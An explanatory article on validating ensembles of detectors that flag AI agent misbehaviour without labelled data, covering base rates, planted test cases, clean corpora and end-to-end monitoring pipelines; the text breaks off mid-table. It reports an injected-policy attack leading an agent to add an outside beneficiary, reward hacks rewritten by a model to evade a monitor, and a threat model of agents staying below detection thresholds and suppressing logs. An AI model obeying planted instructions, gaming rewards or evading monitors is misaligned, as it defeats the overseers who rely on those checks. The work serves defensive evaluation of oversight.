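# Validating a multi-detector ensemble for AI agent misbehaviour without labelled examples

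## What a behavioural ensemble does and why labelled misbehaviour is missing

A behavioural ensemble is a set of detectors that read the records of what an AI agent did and together flag the sessions that look like misbehaviour. An AI agent here is a program built around a large language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox, query a database or send a payment. The model receives the result of each call before choosing the next one. A trajectory is the ordered record of one session, made up of the messages, the tool calls, their results and, where available, the model's written reasoning. A detector is anything that turns a trajectory into a suspicion score or a yes/no flag, from a one-line rule to a second language model.

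Misbehaviour is conduct that breaks the agent's instructions, permissions or stated rules, though researchers disagree about whether it also requires intent. The obvious way to test an ensemble is to run it on labelled trajectories and count its mistakes. A label is a judgement, treated as correct, about whether a trajectory contains misbehaviour. Hardly anyone has enough labelled trajectories from agents in ordinary use, and labelled examples of misbehaviour are the scarcest.

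### An example ensemble

Suppose a company gives an agent routine work in its accounts department. The agent reads invoices from a shared mailbox, looks up suppliers in a database and prepares payments for a person to approve. The company watches it with five detectors.

The permission rule holds a list of the tools and folders the agent may use for each kind of task, and flags any call outside the list. The rarity score uses past sessions to estimate how often each tool call follows the one before it, and rises when a session contains calls that seldom occur in that order. The data-flow rule tracks text from confidential sources and flags the session if the agent sends any of that text outside the company. The volume check counts tool calls and the records the agent reads, and compares the counts with the usual range. A language-model reviewer receives the user's request and the whole trajectory,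 and returns a score between 0 and 1 with a short explanation.

Now an employee asks the agent to sort out a dispute over unpaid bills. The agent pulls 400 invoices, puts them in a spreadsheet and emails it to an outside accountant. Every tool it used was on the list, so the permission rule gives 0. The order of calls was slightly unusual, so the rarity score is 0.3. The data-flow rule gives 1 and the volume check gives 0.8. The reviewer gives 0.4, because the request mentions the dispute but not the accountant. Whether this is misbehaviour depends on whether the employee was content for the accountant to have the invoices, which the trajectory does not show.

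One commercial product of this kind is Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, lightweight statistical and machine-learning models first flag unusual sessions. A second layer reasons over those sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation, and a third can examine individual tool calls and their parameters. In an example from Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent repeatedly calls its listing tool with new offsets until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy. The first layer flags the session for its volume and repetition, the second identifies systematic scraping, and the system issues a critical-severity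 finding with a probability of 95%.

The system itself generates that 95% figure. Checking it would require collecting many findings with the same score and confirming that about 95 in 100 were real. A Google engineer described to Help Net Security a feature that will let customers write their own detectors and validate their accuracy on past traffic. This has the same problem, because past traffic can show how often a new detector fires, but measuring its accuracy requires somebody to have already judged the traffic.

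### Combining the outputs

The simplest way to combine detectors is the "any" rule, which flags a session if at least one detector does. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several sessions, applies the same rule across sessions. A language model judges each session in isolation, and the whole scenario counts as suspicious if any session does. A majority vote is stricter and requires more than half of the detectors to flag the session. A mean score averages the detectors' outputs, after the builder has put them on a common scale, and flags the session if the average passes a threshold. In *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, an Internet-Draft that lapsed in October 2026, Sharif (2026) proposes a similar weighted composite of the rate of events, the mix of event types, the choice of tools and the agreement with comparable agents. Sharif leaves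 the weights to the builder.

The three rules give different results for the invoice session. Under "any", the data-flow rule alone is enough to flag the session. Under a majority vote, with a cut-off of 0.5 for each detector, only two of the five flag it, so the session passes. The mean is 0.5, so the outcome depends on the builder's threshold.

The choice also determines how many false alarms the ensemble raises. Suppose eight detectors each wrongly flag 1% of benign sessions, and their errors are independent. The chance that none of them flags a given benign session is 0.99⁸, or 0.923, so the "any" rule flags 7.7% of benign sessions. With the accounts department's five detectors, also at 1% each, the rule flags 4.9%. A majority vote among those five raises a false alarm only when at least three are wrong about the same session, which happens in about one benign session in 100,000.

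The drawback of majority voting is that it misses more cases. If each of the five detectors independently catches 40% of misbehaving sessions, flagging a session when any detector fires catches 92% of them, while a majority vote catches 32%. The loss could well be larger, since the detectors cover different kinds of behaviour. When confidential text leaves the company through a permitted tool at a normal volume, the data-flow rule may be the only detector able to flag it. The percentages also assume that the detectors are independent, which will often be false when they read the same trajectory.

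Google's layers instead form a chain, in which the reasoning layer examines only what the first layer passes on. This keeps costs and false alarms down, but the chain misses any misbehaving session that either layer misses. If the first layer passed on 70% of misbehaving sessions and the second recognised 90% of those, the chain would catch 63%. Improving the second layer could not raise that above 70%.

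### Recall, precision and the base rate

Once a session has both a flag and a label, it falls into one of four groups. A misbehaving session is a true positive (TP) if the ensemble flags it and a false negative (FN) if not. A benign session is a false positive (FP) if the ensemble flags it and a true negative (TN) if not. The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of misbehaving trajectories that the ensemble flags.
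- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign trajectories that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged trajectories that really contain misbehaviour.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / (all trajectories), the share of all trajectories that contain misbehaviour.

Recall and precision are easy to mix up. *SoK* (2023), a survey of evaluations in industrial intrusion detection, gives the right formula for precision but then describes precision as the share of existing attacks that a system detects, which is recall.

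Two further measures each summarise a detector in one number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC), needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen misbehaving trajectory gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

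Suppose an ensemble has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. In a test on 500 misbehaving and 500 benign sessions, it flags 450 misbehaving sessions and 50 benign ones, so its precision is 90%. The company then runs it on 100,000 real sessions, of which one in 1,000 is bad. It flags 90 of the 100 bad sessions and 9,990 of the 99,900 benign ones, so its precision is about 0.9%. Recall and the false positive rate are unchanged, but precision is lower because a much larger share of the sessions are benign.

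Precision is bR / (bR + (1 − b)F), where b is the base rate of misbehaviour, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. The table shows the same ensemble's precision at different base rates.

| Share of sessions that misbehave | Precision | False alerts per true alert | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 50% | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 8.3% | 11 | 0.15 |
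| 0.1% | 0.9% | 111 | 0.02 |

At the lowest base rate, the ensemble would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alerts to be real. The eight-detector "any" rule has a false positive rate of 7.7%, so its precision at that base rate would be only 1.3% even if it caught every bad session.

Stefan Axelsson described the base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers in the field were still not accounting for it. Most machine-learning systems in that review had false positive rates of around one in a hundred, with a rare exception at one in a thousand.

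Evaluations of agent detectors follow the same pattern. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that work on agent trajectories. In the test sets that included both normal and abnormal samples, between 16% and 86% of the samples were attacks or anomalies, and no evaluation varied that share. They then tested their own detectors on trajectories of agents hijacked through planted instructions. One simple statistical model had an AUC of 0.879, a recall of 0.771 and a false positive rate of 0.192. These rates imply a precision of about 80% on its nearly balanced test pool, but only 7.6% at a 2% attack rate, with 12.2 false alerts for each true one, and 0.4% at a 0.1% attack rate.

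### How the test set moves the score

In the last column of the table, F1 falls from 0.94 to 0.02 although the ensemble doesn't change. The same effect can also raise F1, so an evaluator can use it, knowingly or not, to make a detector look better.

In *Anomaly Detection*, Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) used one standard model on three public datasets to show that changing the evaluation protocol can raise F1. The model learns only from normal records, so the anomalies in the training portion go unused. Under a clean protocol, the evaluator discards them and tests on 20% of the data, which gave an F1 of 0.102 on the Kddcup dataset. F1 rose to 0.762 when the team moved the unused anomalies into the test set and also set the threshold there. They then cut the test portion to 5% of the data, which removed normal records but kept all the anomalies, and F1 rose to 0.940. Choosing the best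 threshold after the fact raised it to 0.971. The AUC stayed between 0.735 and 0.737 throughout. Part of the first increase came from the new threshold, but the team also proved that F1 rises with the share of anomalies even when the threshold is fixed.

Their advice to drop F1 and report AUC alone is sensible for comparing two models but insufficient for deciding whether to deploy one. AUC does not measure how many alerts an analyst will receive, as the detector with 0.879 shows. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2022) similarly complains that researchers tend to evaluate scores, while practitioners need decisions, which require someone to set a threshold. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare events, but warns that both can mislead if the test set inflates the share of attacks.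 The two positions are compatible, since AUC can rank candidates and precision at a stated base rate can show whether the top-ranked one is usable.

Precision depends on the kind of benign sessions in the test set as well as on the base rate. At a 2% attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues' model had a precision of 11.7% when the benign sessions were all ordinary, and 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", which the benchmark's makers had designed to be difficult. A precision figure should therefore be reported with both the share of bad sessions and the kind of benign ones.

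### Why the labels are missing

All of these measures require labels. Calculating recall requires a set of sessions known to be bad, and calculating precision requires somebody to check the flags. The base rate, on which the formula depends heavily, is also unknown without labels.

Part of the difficulty is that anomalies are rare by nature, so an expert has to go through a very large dataset to find enough of them, as Olteanu and colleagues point out. If one session in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who reads sessions at random must read about 100,000 to find 100 bad ones. Reading only the sessions the ensemble flags is much quicker, but reviewers still confirm few of them (21 of 610 in Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt*). This approach also leaves recall unknown, because nobody reads the sessions the ensemble didn't flag.

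Reading trajectories is also slow. For *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of agent trajectories with the errors marked, annotators took 30 to 40 minutes on each trajectory. Four rounds of checking added 20 minutes each, bringing the total to 110 to 120 minutes. *MAADBench* (2026), which compares labelling effort across benchmarks, lists another project that spent 84.3 person-hours on 184 trajectories. In *Counsel* (2026), people only had to assess suspected errors that a model had already marked, but they still needed 20 to 30 minutes per trajectory. At 20 minutes each, the 100,000 sessions above would take about 33,000 hours, or about eighteen working years.

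And these annotators were mostly looking for mistakes. Misbehaviour can take longer to establish because the reviewer may have to find out who authorised what, as in the invoice case. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports a survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI, in which just over half of the respondents said their organisations typically need at least four hours to investigate and repair a behavioural anomaly after detecting it. That figure covers all anomalies, not only those involving agents, and it comes from a company that sells monitoring. Even so, investigation time matters because there can be many alerts. Codenotary, another vendor, monitors more than three million agent interactions a day and flags about 7% of them, according to Techzine's *New AI runtime risks demand large-scale AI runtime telemetry*. Checking those roughly 210,000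 daily flags at one minute each would occupy more than 430 people full time.

An agent may also hide what it does, or an attacker may hide it. Sharif describes a compromised agent that works out the detection thresholds and stays below them, an adversary who shifts an agent's normal pattern so gradually that later abuse looks ordinary, and another who suppresses log entries. These scenarios come from a threat model, which doesn't measure how often they happen. Concealment affects labels as well as detectors, because a human reviewer usually works from the same record as the ensemble and will mark the session benign if the concealment succeeds. Confirmed cases will therefore over-represent poorly hidden misbehaviour, and recall measured on them will probably be too high.

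Confirmed cases are rarely shared widely. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that activity logs may contain personal and other sensitive information, and suggests that incident reports could include redacted logs or only the non-sensitive parts. Redaction can remove the arguments and tool results that made a session suspicious. A separate Google service keeps no information about activity in which it finds no incident, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*. This is a reasonable privacy choice, but it leaves no record of the incidents the service missed for anyone to label.

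Labelled examples also go out of date. *openai shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, who wrote that novel risks can emerge as AI systems work over longer time horizons. He was introducing an account of problems that OpenAI had observed with an unreleased model inside the company. A collection of last year's misbehaviour may contain nothing similar. A large collection doesn't help much either because, as Olteanu and colleagues observe, anomalies are unrelated examples that can differ vastly from one another, whereas normal data form a well-defined class. For agents, it is doubtful that even normal behaviour is well defined. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* reports that 43.6% of the 525 security professionals in the Abnormal AI survey had difficulty defining it.

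Builders have turned to four substitutes for labelled misbehaviour. Some plant misbehaviour by editing trajectories, simulating misbehaving agents or instructing agents to misbehave, then count how much of it the ensemble catches. Others gather trajectories that they assume to be clean and treat departures from them as suspicious. A third option is to run several detectors on the same unlabelled sessions and estimate their error rates from how they agree and disagree. The fourth and most expensive is to have people review a small sample of real sessions by hand. Sceptics object to all four on the ground that competent reviewers cannot yet agree on what counts as misbehaviour, so there is no settled label to substitute for.

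## The view that planted misbehaviour can measure detection

Planting is the most direct of the four substitutes. The tester mixes planted trajectories with benign ones and knows which are which, so nobody has to search ordinary sessions for misbehaviour.

Other fields where failures are rare already use planted cases to measure detection. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray feeds of airport screeners and records how often they notice, which gives a detection rate even for screeners who never see a real bomb. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patient samples.

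Evaluators can estimate recall with some precision when they know the labels. If an ensemble flags 270 of 300 planted sessions, its estimated recall on that kind of session is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

The tester also decides what to plant. In the accounts department, that could be a payment to a supplier whose bank details have just changed, or an agent slowly copying the supplier database over several days, even if neither has ever happened there. The tester can make each case harder to spot, and can rerun the same set whenever somebody changes a threshold or replaces the language-model reviewer. If the new version flags 240 of the 300 sessions instead of 270, the change has probably made the ensemble worse.

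Anthropic used most of these advantages in an April 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company monitors its training runs for reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. It ran a key component of the monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, and about 90% of them triggered the component often enough that they would have counted as a severe issue had they emerged in training. The component was unreliable on hacks in which the model completes only the graded part of a task, and on one in which the model states a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepts it.

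Anthropic then made the test harder by having Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts that the component had reliably caught. After a single rewrite, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. When the model could rewrite up to ten times and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it brought about 40% of the hacks below the threshold. Anthropic considers this second condition unrealistically adversarial, since it does not train its models against the monitor. The 90% figure is the share of hacks that the component caught often enough, not the share of trajectories it flagged, and it covers one component of a larger system.

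### Editing a good trajectory

One way to make a bad trajectory is to spoil a good one. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale to build the TrajBench dataset. They started with 37,625 trajectories from AgentBank, a collection of expert demonstrations in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and tasks for an agent with a simulated body. A validator model removed those with faulty reasoning, which left 34,436.

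The pipeline then altered one step in each trajectory, preferably from the middle, and a strong language model wrote the rest of the session as it might have continued after that error. The pipeline labelled the new trajectory as anomalous and recorded the altered step as the place where it went wrong, so no annotator had to find the error.

The alterations produce three types of anomaly in roughly equal numbers. In a task failure, the agent reasons wrongly or calls a tool incorrectly. In process inefficiency, the agent gets the right result but loops or takes a detour. In unwarranted continuation, the agent carries on when it should stop, for example because the pipeline has removed a tool the task needs or a tool result has already shown that the task is complete.

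This produced 31,742 usable anomalous trajectories. The team paired each one with its source, so TrajBench has 63,484 trajectories, half of them anomalous. Human annotators reviewed a sample of 500 and agreed with the pipeline on the type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and on the step in 94.5%.

The team trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 90% of the data and tested it on the rest. Training raised its recall from 69.0% to 82.5% and its precision from 79.1% to 82.9%. An untrained model twice the size had a recall of 69.6%, no better than the small one before training. Locating the error was much harder. The small model named the right step and described the error adequately in 53.8% of cases after training, compared with 5.5% before. Half of the test set is anomalous, so precision would be much lower at a realistic base rate.

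Most of these anomalies are not misbehaviour. An agent that cleans the same object twice has wasted a step without breaking any rule, so TrajBench measures how well a detector finds procedural faults. A builder could use the same pipeline to plant misbehaviour instead, for instance by adding an outside recipient to an email or inserting a step where the agent opens a folder without permission.

### Simulating the agent and its tools

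Editing needs a supply of good trajectories. The alternative is to have a language model write the whole session, including the agent's thoughts, its tool calls and the tools' results. For *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) used one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to write 12,536 sessions set in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work. They study indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read.

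In one of the banking sessions, a user wants to apply for a loan and check the fees. The agent looks up the credit score, the balance and the fees. The last result contains a false policy requiring applicants to send sensitive information to a "security audit" address outside the bank. The agent treats the policy as genuine and adds that address as a beneficiary.

Each of the 71,024 steps has one of four labels. A benign step serves the user's task, and a hijacked step serves the attacker's goal. At an injection point, the tool result contains an instruction that the agent then obeys. At a failed injection, the agent receives a hidden instruction but refuses it. In the loan session, the first two steps are benign, the fee lookup is the injection point, and the last step is hijacked.

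Pinjari and Saint-Germain also tested a deliberately crude detector, a logistic regression on six surface features such as the number of steps, whether there was an outside recipient, and the number of suspicious words. The table shows how often it flagged each kind of session in the test portion.

| Kind of session | Number in dataset | Flagged by the crude detector |
|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys the attacker to the end | 3,136 | 88.0% |
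| Agent obeys for one or two steps, then recovers | 1,500 | 8.2% |
| Agent slips in one hijacked step later on | 900 | 23.1% |
| Attack arrives and the agent refuses | 1,500 | 18.7% |
| Legitimate session that looks suspicious | 1,500 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary benign session | 4,000 | 10.5% |

This shows the main attraction of planting, since it would take extraordinary luck to collect 900 real sessions with a single hijacked step among normal ones. It also shows that a single recall figure from planted cases depends on the mixture of attacks the tester chose. The detector's overall recall was 55.4%, largely because more than half of the attacks were of the easiest kind. With equal numbers of the three kinds, it would have been about 40%. Nobody knows the mixture in real use, so testers should report recall separately for each kind of misbehaviour.

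The sessions in the fifth row are close to what a matched benign case should be. In one, a retrieved email asks for a document to be sent to an audit address, but the address belongs to the user's own company. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that these cases could be harder. Few involve a legitimate recipient outside the company, although an outside recipient is the feature that the crude detector relies on most.

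A label "known by construction" still needs checking. The instructions to the generating model specified which labels each kind of session should have, and a program rejected any session that broke the required structure. But an early draft described the labels loosely, and fewer than one in ten labels in attacked sessions were correct, so the team rewrote the instructions. In a manual audit of 1,200 finished sessions, 99.6% of the labels were right. When the team also asked the generating model to review the finished sessions, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 legitimate sessions that looked suspicious, mostly because of how they looked.

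Pinjari and Saint-Germain say their dataset cannot measure how often attacks succeed against live agents, because no live agent took part. They also consider it unsuitable for classifying attackers' goals, because the generating model tended to turn every goal into sending data to an outside address. The sessions have between 3 and 11 steps, one model wrote all of them, and the injection nearly always comes at the second or third step. Whether results carry over to real agent records is untested.

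### Inserting scenarios into real activity logs

The third method adds planted misbehaviour to real ordinary activity. Its best example predates language-model agents and concerns human employees. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues, 2014) reports a test on eight months of computer records from about 5,500 users at a large corporation. The records covered logins, emails, file operations, printing and web addresses, with around 1,000 events per user on an active day.

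A separate red team from CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, planted the misbehaviour. It wrote scenarios based on documented insider cases and looked for real users whose behaviour already fitted the characters in them. It then created synthetic events for those users and added them to the genuine records. Over the eight months it planted 27 instances of 13 scenarios, with at most five scenarios in any month.

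The red team had no detailed technical knowledge of the detectors. The detectors' builders did not train on the test data, and they did not know which scenarios the red team had inserted, or when, until the red team described them for scoring. They did write some detectors for scenarios they thought likely, such as a saboteur with a technical job who abruptly destroys data. Much of the result's value comes from this separation, because builders who plant their own test cases tend to plant what their detectors already look for.

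The selection procedure for the ensemble used no labels. It first pooled the 1% of user-days that each detector scored as most anomalous into a consensus list. It started the ensemble with the detector whose scores correlated best with that list. It then tried the other detectors in turn, beginning with those least like the current ensemble, and kept each one that did not weaken the ensemble's correlation with the list. The final score was the average of the selected detectors' scores.

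The ensemble's AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 across the eight months, while the AUC of each month's best single detector ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. Each month, the ensemble's AUC was between 90.6% and 100% of the best detector's. The article's abstract states that the ensemble came within 5% of the best detector, which is true of six months, but the gap was about 9% in September and October 2012. The comparison is also demanding, because the best detector changed from month to month and nobody could have identified it without the answers. In the four months that allowed a comparison with detectors written for similar scenarios, the ensemble outperformed those detectors, by 40% in two of the months.

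Young and colleagues also give figures on an analyst's workload. In October 2012 the red team planted two groups of three employees who were secretly starting a business, and their planted events made up about 0.0003% of that month's records. The best detector ranked one group's most suspicious user-day 17th out of roughly 150,000 and the other's 13th, so an analyst working down the list would have found both groups within 17 user-days. These ranks come from the best detector, not the ensemble.

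Real background activity is a strength of this design, but it may include unlabelled misbehaviour. The test treated every user-day without planted events as negative, so detecting a genuine insider among the 5,500 users would have counted as a false alarm.

Adding events to an agent's record is harder than adding them to an office worker's log, where many events stand alone, because an agent reads the result of each tool call before it writes the next step. If a tester inserts a call that emails a spreadsheet and the agent's later messages never refer to it, the omission could reveal that the call was planted. Still, Pistillo and colleagues report that their organisation, Apollo Research, has seeded failures of varying severity into real agent trajectories to test automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI.

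### Traces that the planting leaves behind

The most serious technical objection to planting is that it leaves traces, which a detector can learn instead of misbehaviour. AgentDrift contains an unusually clear example. Each session has a "world", an invented user with an employer, an email address and some contacts. The team generated the different kinds of session in parallel, and in four of the five domains many of the generation jobs drew their own sets of worlds. As a result, most worlds in those domains appear in only one kind of session.

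Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured the problem with a simple lookup that finds each test session's world in the training data and predicts the kind of session that world usually belonged to. The lookup uses no information about what the agent did, yet it classified 86.1% of the test sessions correctly as attacked or not attacked. Always guessing "not attacked" would have scored 55.8%. The lookup's accuracy was between 93.3% and 98.2% in the four affected domains, but only 47.7% in the email domain, where all the kinds of session shared one set of worlds. A detector trained on the raw text could therefore appear excellent without having learned anything about attacks. The planted instructions are also repetitive, and 28.9% of them name an address at the same invented internet domain.

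TrajBench may have a similar problem. Its normal trajectories are unedited, but a language model wrote everything after the altered step in the anomalous ones. A detector could learn to recognise that model's style or the point where its text begins. Liu and colleagues trained a detector without any of the embodied tasks and then tested it on them. Its F1, averaged over the normal and anomalous classes, was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for a detector trained on all the domains. They interpreted this as evidence that the detector had learned a general skill. But the same pipeline made the anomalies in every domain, so a detector that had learned to recognise traces of the pipeline would transfer equally well.

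Inserted events can leave traces too. Because they are added to a user's normal work, they raise the day's total, and a volume check might respond to that total alone.

The best check is to apply harmless edits to benign trajectories in the same way. For TrajBench, that would mean picking a step by the same rule, changing it to an equally good alternative, and having the same model write the rest of a legitimate session. For an activity log, the tester would add the same number of innocent events. The tester then labels these trajectories benign and compares the flag rates.

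Suppose an ensemble flags 5% of unedited benign sessions, 85% of sessions with a harmful edit and 45% of sessions with a harmless edit. Its reported recall would be 85%, but editing alone raises the flag rate from 5% to 45%, and real misbehaviour involves no editing. Without the traces of editing, recall could be as low as 40%, if the ensemble detected misbehaviour only in sessions that the traces would not have caused it to flag, or as high as 85%, if it would have flagged all the same sessions without them. If the ensemble flagged only 6% of the harmlessly edited sessions, the 85% would be much more credible. A reviewer has to confirm that the harmless edits are harmless, since a model that rewrites half a session may introduce a fault by accident.

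Other checks take less work. A tester can show the detector only the part of each session before the planted step. Nothing bad has happened by then, so if the detector flags these sessions more often than benign ones, it is reacting to something other than the misbehaviour. The AgentDrift lookup would fail this test, because the invented user is there from the start. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend replacing names and addresses with placeholders, or dividing the data so that no world appears in both the training and the test portions. They also suggest masking the repeated addresses and sums of money. None of these measures can show that the planted misbehaviour resembles real misbehaviour, which a later section discusses.

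### Following a planted case to a human decision

A flag is useful only if somebody acts on it, and in the companies that build the most advanced models, several stages come between the first flag and a human decision. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concerns this kind of monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic. "Offline" means that the monitors, which are AI models, read the transcripts of internal agents after the agents have acted. Human reviewers then judge the suspicious cases. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts constructed to contain the harmful actions that a misaligned model might take.

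GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge from the published results how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's system works as a whole. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard flagged transcripts. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

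The later stages remove nearly all flagged transcripts. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected. Even a detector with excellent recall could therefore contribute little if the filters rank its true alerts below the false ones. Pistillo and colleagues add that nobody has published a test of the human reviewers comparable to the tests of the monitors. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its summarisation and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

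GovAI therefore recommends that companies report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review, and the share of those that the reviewers escalate. Suppose a tester plants 1,000 bad sessions:

- The ensemble flags 90%, leaving 900.
- The filters pass on 70% of the flagged sessions, leaving 630.
- Reviewers escalate 80% of the sessions they receive, leaving 504.

End-to-end recall is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%, although a report on the ensemble alone would give 90%. Improving the filters would help most, since perfect filters would raise end-to-end recall to 72%, whereas a perfect ensemble would raise it only to 56%. If the monitoring covers only part of the agents' activity, end-to-end recall is lower still, which is why GovAI also asks companies to report coverage.

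Each percentage must be measured on the cases that the previous stage passed on. If a company tests its reviewers on a fresh set of planted sessions and then multiplies the results, it may get the wrong answer. The filters will probably have removed the subtler cases, so those that reach reviewers in practice may be easier than the fresh set. Sending the same planted cases through every stage avoids this problem.

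Testing the reviewers is slow because they read few sessions. If they review 50 a week and one in ten is planted, they will take 20 weeks to see 100 planted sessions. If they escalated 80 of those, the margin of error would still be about eight percentage points. Planting a higher proportion would be faster, but it would teach reviewers to expect tests. Pistillo and colleagues warn that both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so the measured rate probably overstates detection in real use.

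Speed matters too, and GovAI asks companies to report the delay between an attack and its detection. In a real incident at OpenAI described by Pistillo and colleagues, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped. A recall test would count this case as a success because the monitor flagged the behaviour.

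## The view that clean records of normal behaviour are enough

Testers can plant only the misbehaviour they have thought of, but the second substitute for labels, clean records of agents' normal work, requires no bad examples. Companies have plenty of these records, so a builder can model normal work, flag the sessions that depart from it, and count how often the ensemble flags sessions that were fine.

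Statisticians have long worked this way. Goix (2016), in *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?*, describes the shared assumption that anomalies occur where normal data are sparse and are too rare to study directly, so the practical task is to learn how normal data are distributed. For the accounts agent, that means learning from a few months of sessions how many invoices it usually reads and which tool calls tend to follow which. If the agent later copied the whole supplier database, that session would stand out even though no tester had ever planted such a case.

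Another good argument for this view comes from the precision formula. When misbehaviour is rare, precision depends far more on the false positive rate, which clean records measure, than on recall. *The First Positive* (2022) gives a medical example, a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. One false positive per 13,000 healthy people cuts the test's precision from 100% to 4.9%. Lowering its recall from 100% to 90% as well cuts precision only to 4.5%.

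### What a clean corpus can measure

The builder fits the detectors on one part of the clean corpus, the sessions assumed to contain no misbehaviour, and runs the ensemble on the rest. If it flags 100 of 10,000 held-out sessions, the false positive rate is about 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. The tester can break that figure down by type of task, predict how many alerts analysts will get each week, and check whether a new version raises more false alarms than the old one. The sessions have to be held out because a threshold chosen to flag 1% of a set of sessions will flag 1% of that set, whatever its rate on new sessions.

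Recall is out of reach. An ensemble that never flags anything would get a perfect score on a clean corpus.

### No false alarms in 300 sessions

An ensemble that flags none of 300 clean sessions may still have a false positive rate above zero, because a detector with a low rate will often raise no alarms in that many sessions.

Call the true false positive rate p, and assume that the sessions are independent. The chance of no alarms in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

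(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has yet suffered harm. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

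| Clean sessions, none flagged | Highest false positive rate still plausible | False alarms that rate would cause in a million benign sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

So a result of no false alarms in 300 sessions is compatible with 10,000 in a million. As calculated earlier, an ensemble with 90% recall needs a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alerts to be real at a base rate of one in 1,000. Showing that would take about 3,300 clean sessions with no alarms, or about 5,300 with one.

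Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to safety benchmarks, where a clean result means that the model gave no harmful answers. If a model's harm rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying it below 5%. A clean result quickly becomes less informative as the harm rate falls. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% is 77% as likely to give no harmful answers to 520 prompts as a model with half that rate, so the result hardly helps to tell them apart. Likewise, a test with no false alarms would hardly help to distinguish between low false-alarm rates for an ensemble.

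### Repeated runs of the same task

The table assumes independent sessions, and test sets for agents often break that assumption. A tester who runs 30 tasks ten times each has 300 trajectories, but if a task doesn't set off the ensemble on the first run, it probably won't on the next nine.

*Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) calls this the pseudo-replication trap. In its example, an evaluation of four models on three tasks reports a sample size of twelve, although the four runs of each task share the same structure. The paper recommends that every report state which unit it treats as independent.

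The standard correction uses the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of total variation that lies between tasks. At ρ = 0, two runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and at ρ = 1 they always give the same result. With m runs of each task, n sessions carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. The next table applies this formula to 300 sessions, ten runs of each of 30 tasks, with no false alarms.

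| Intraclass correlation | Equivalent independent sessions | Highest false positive rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
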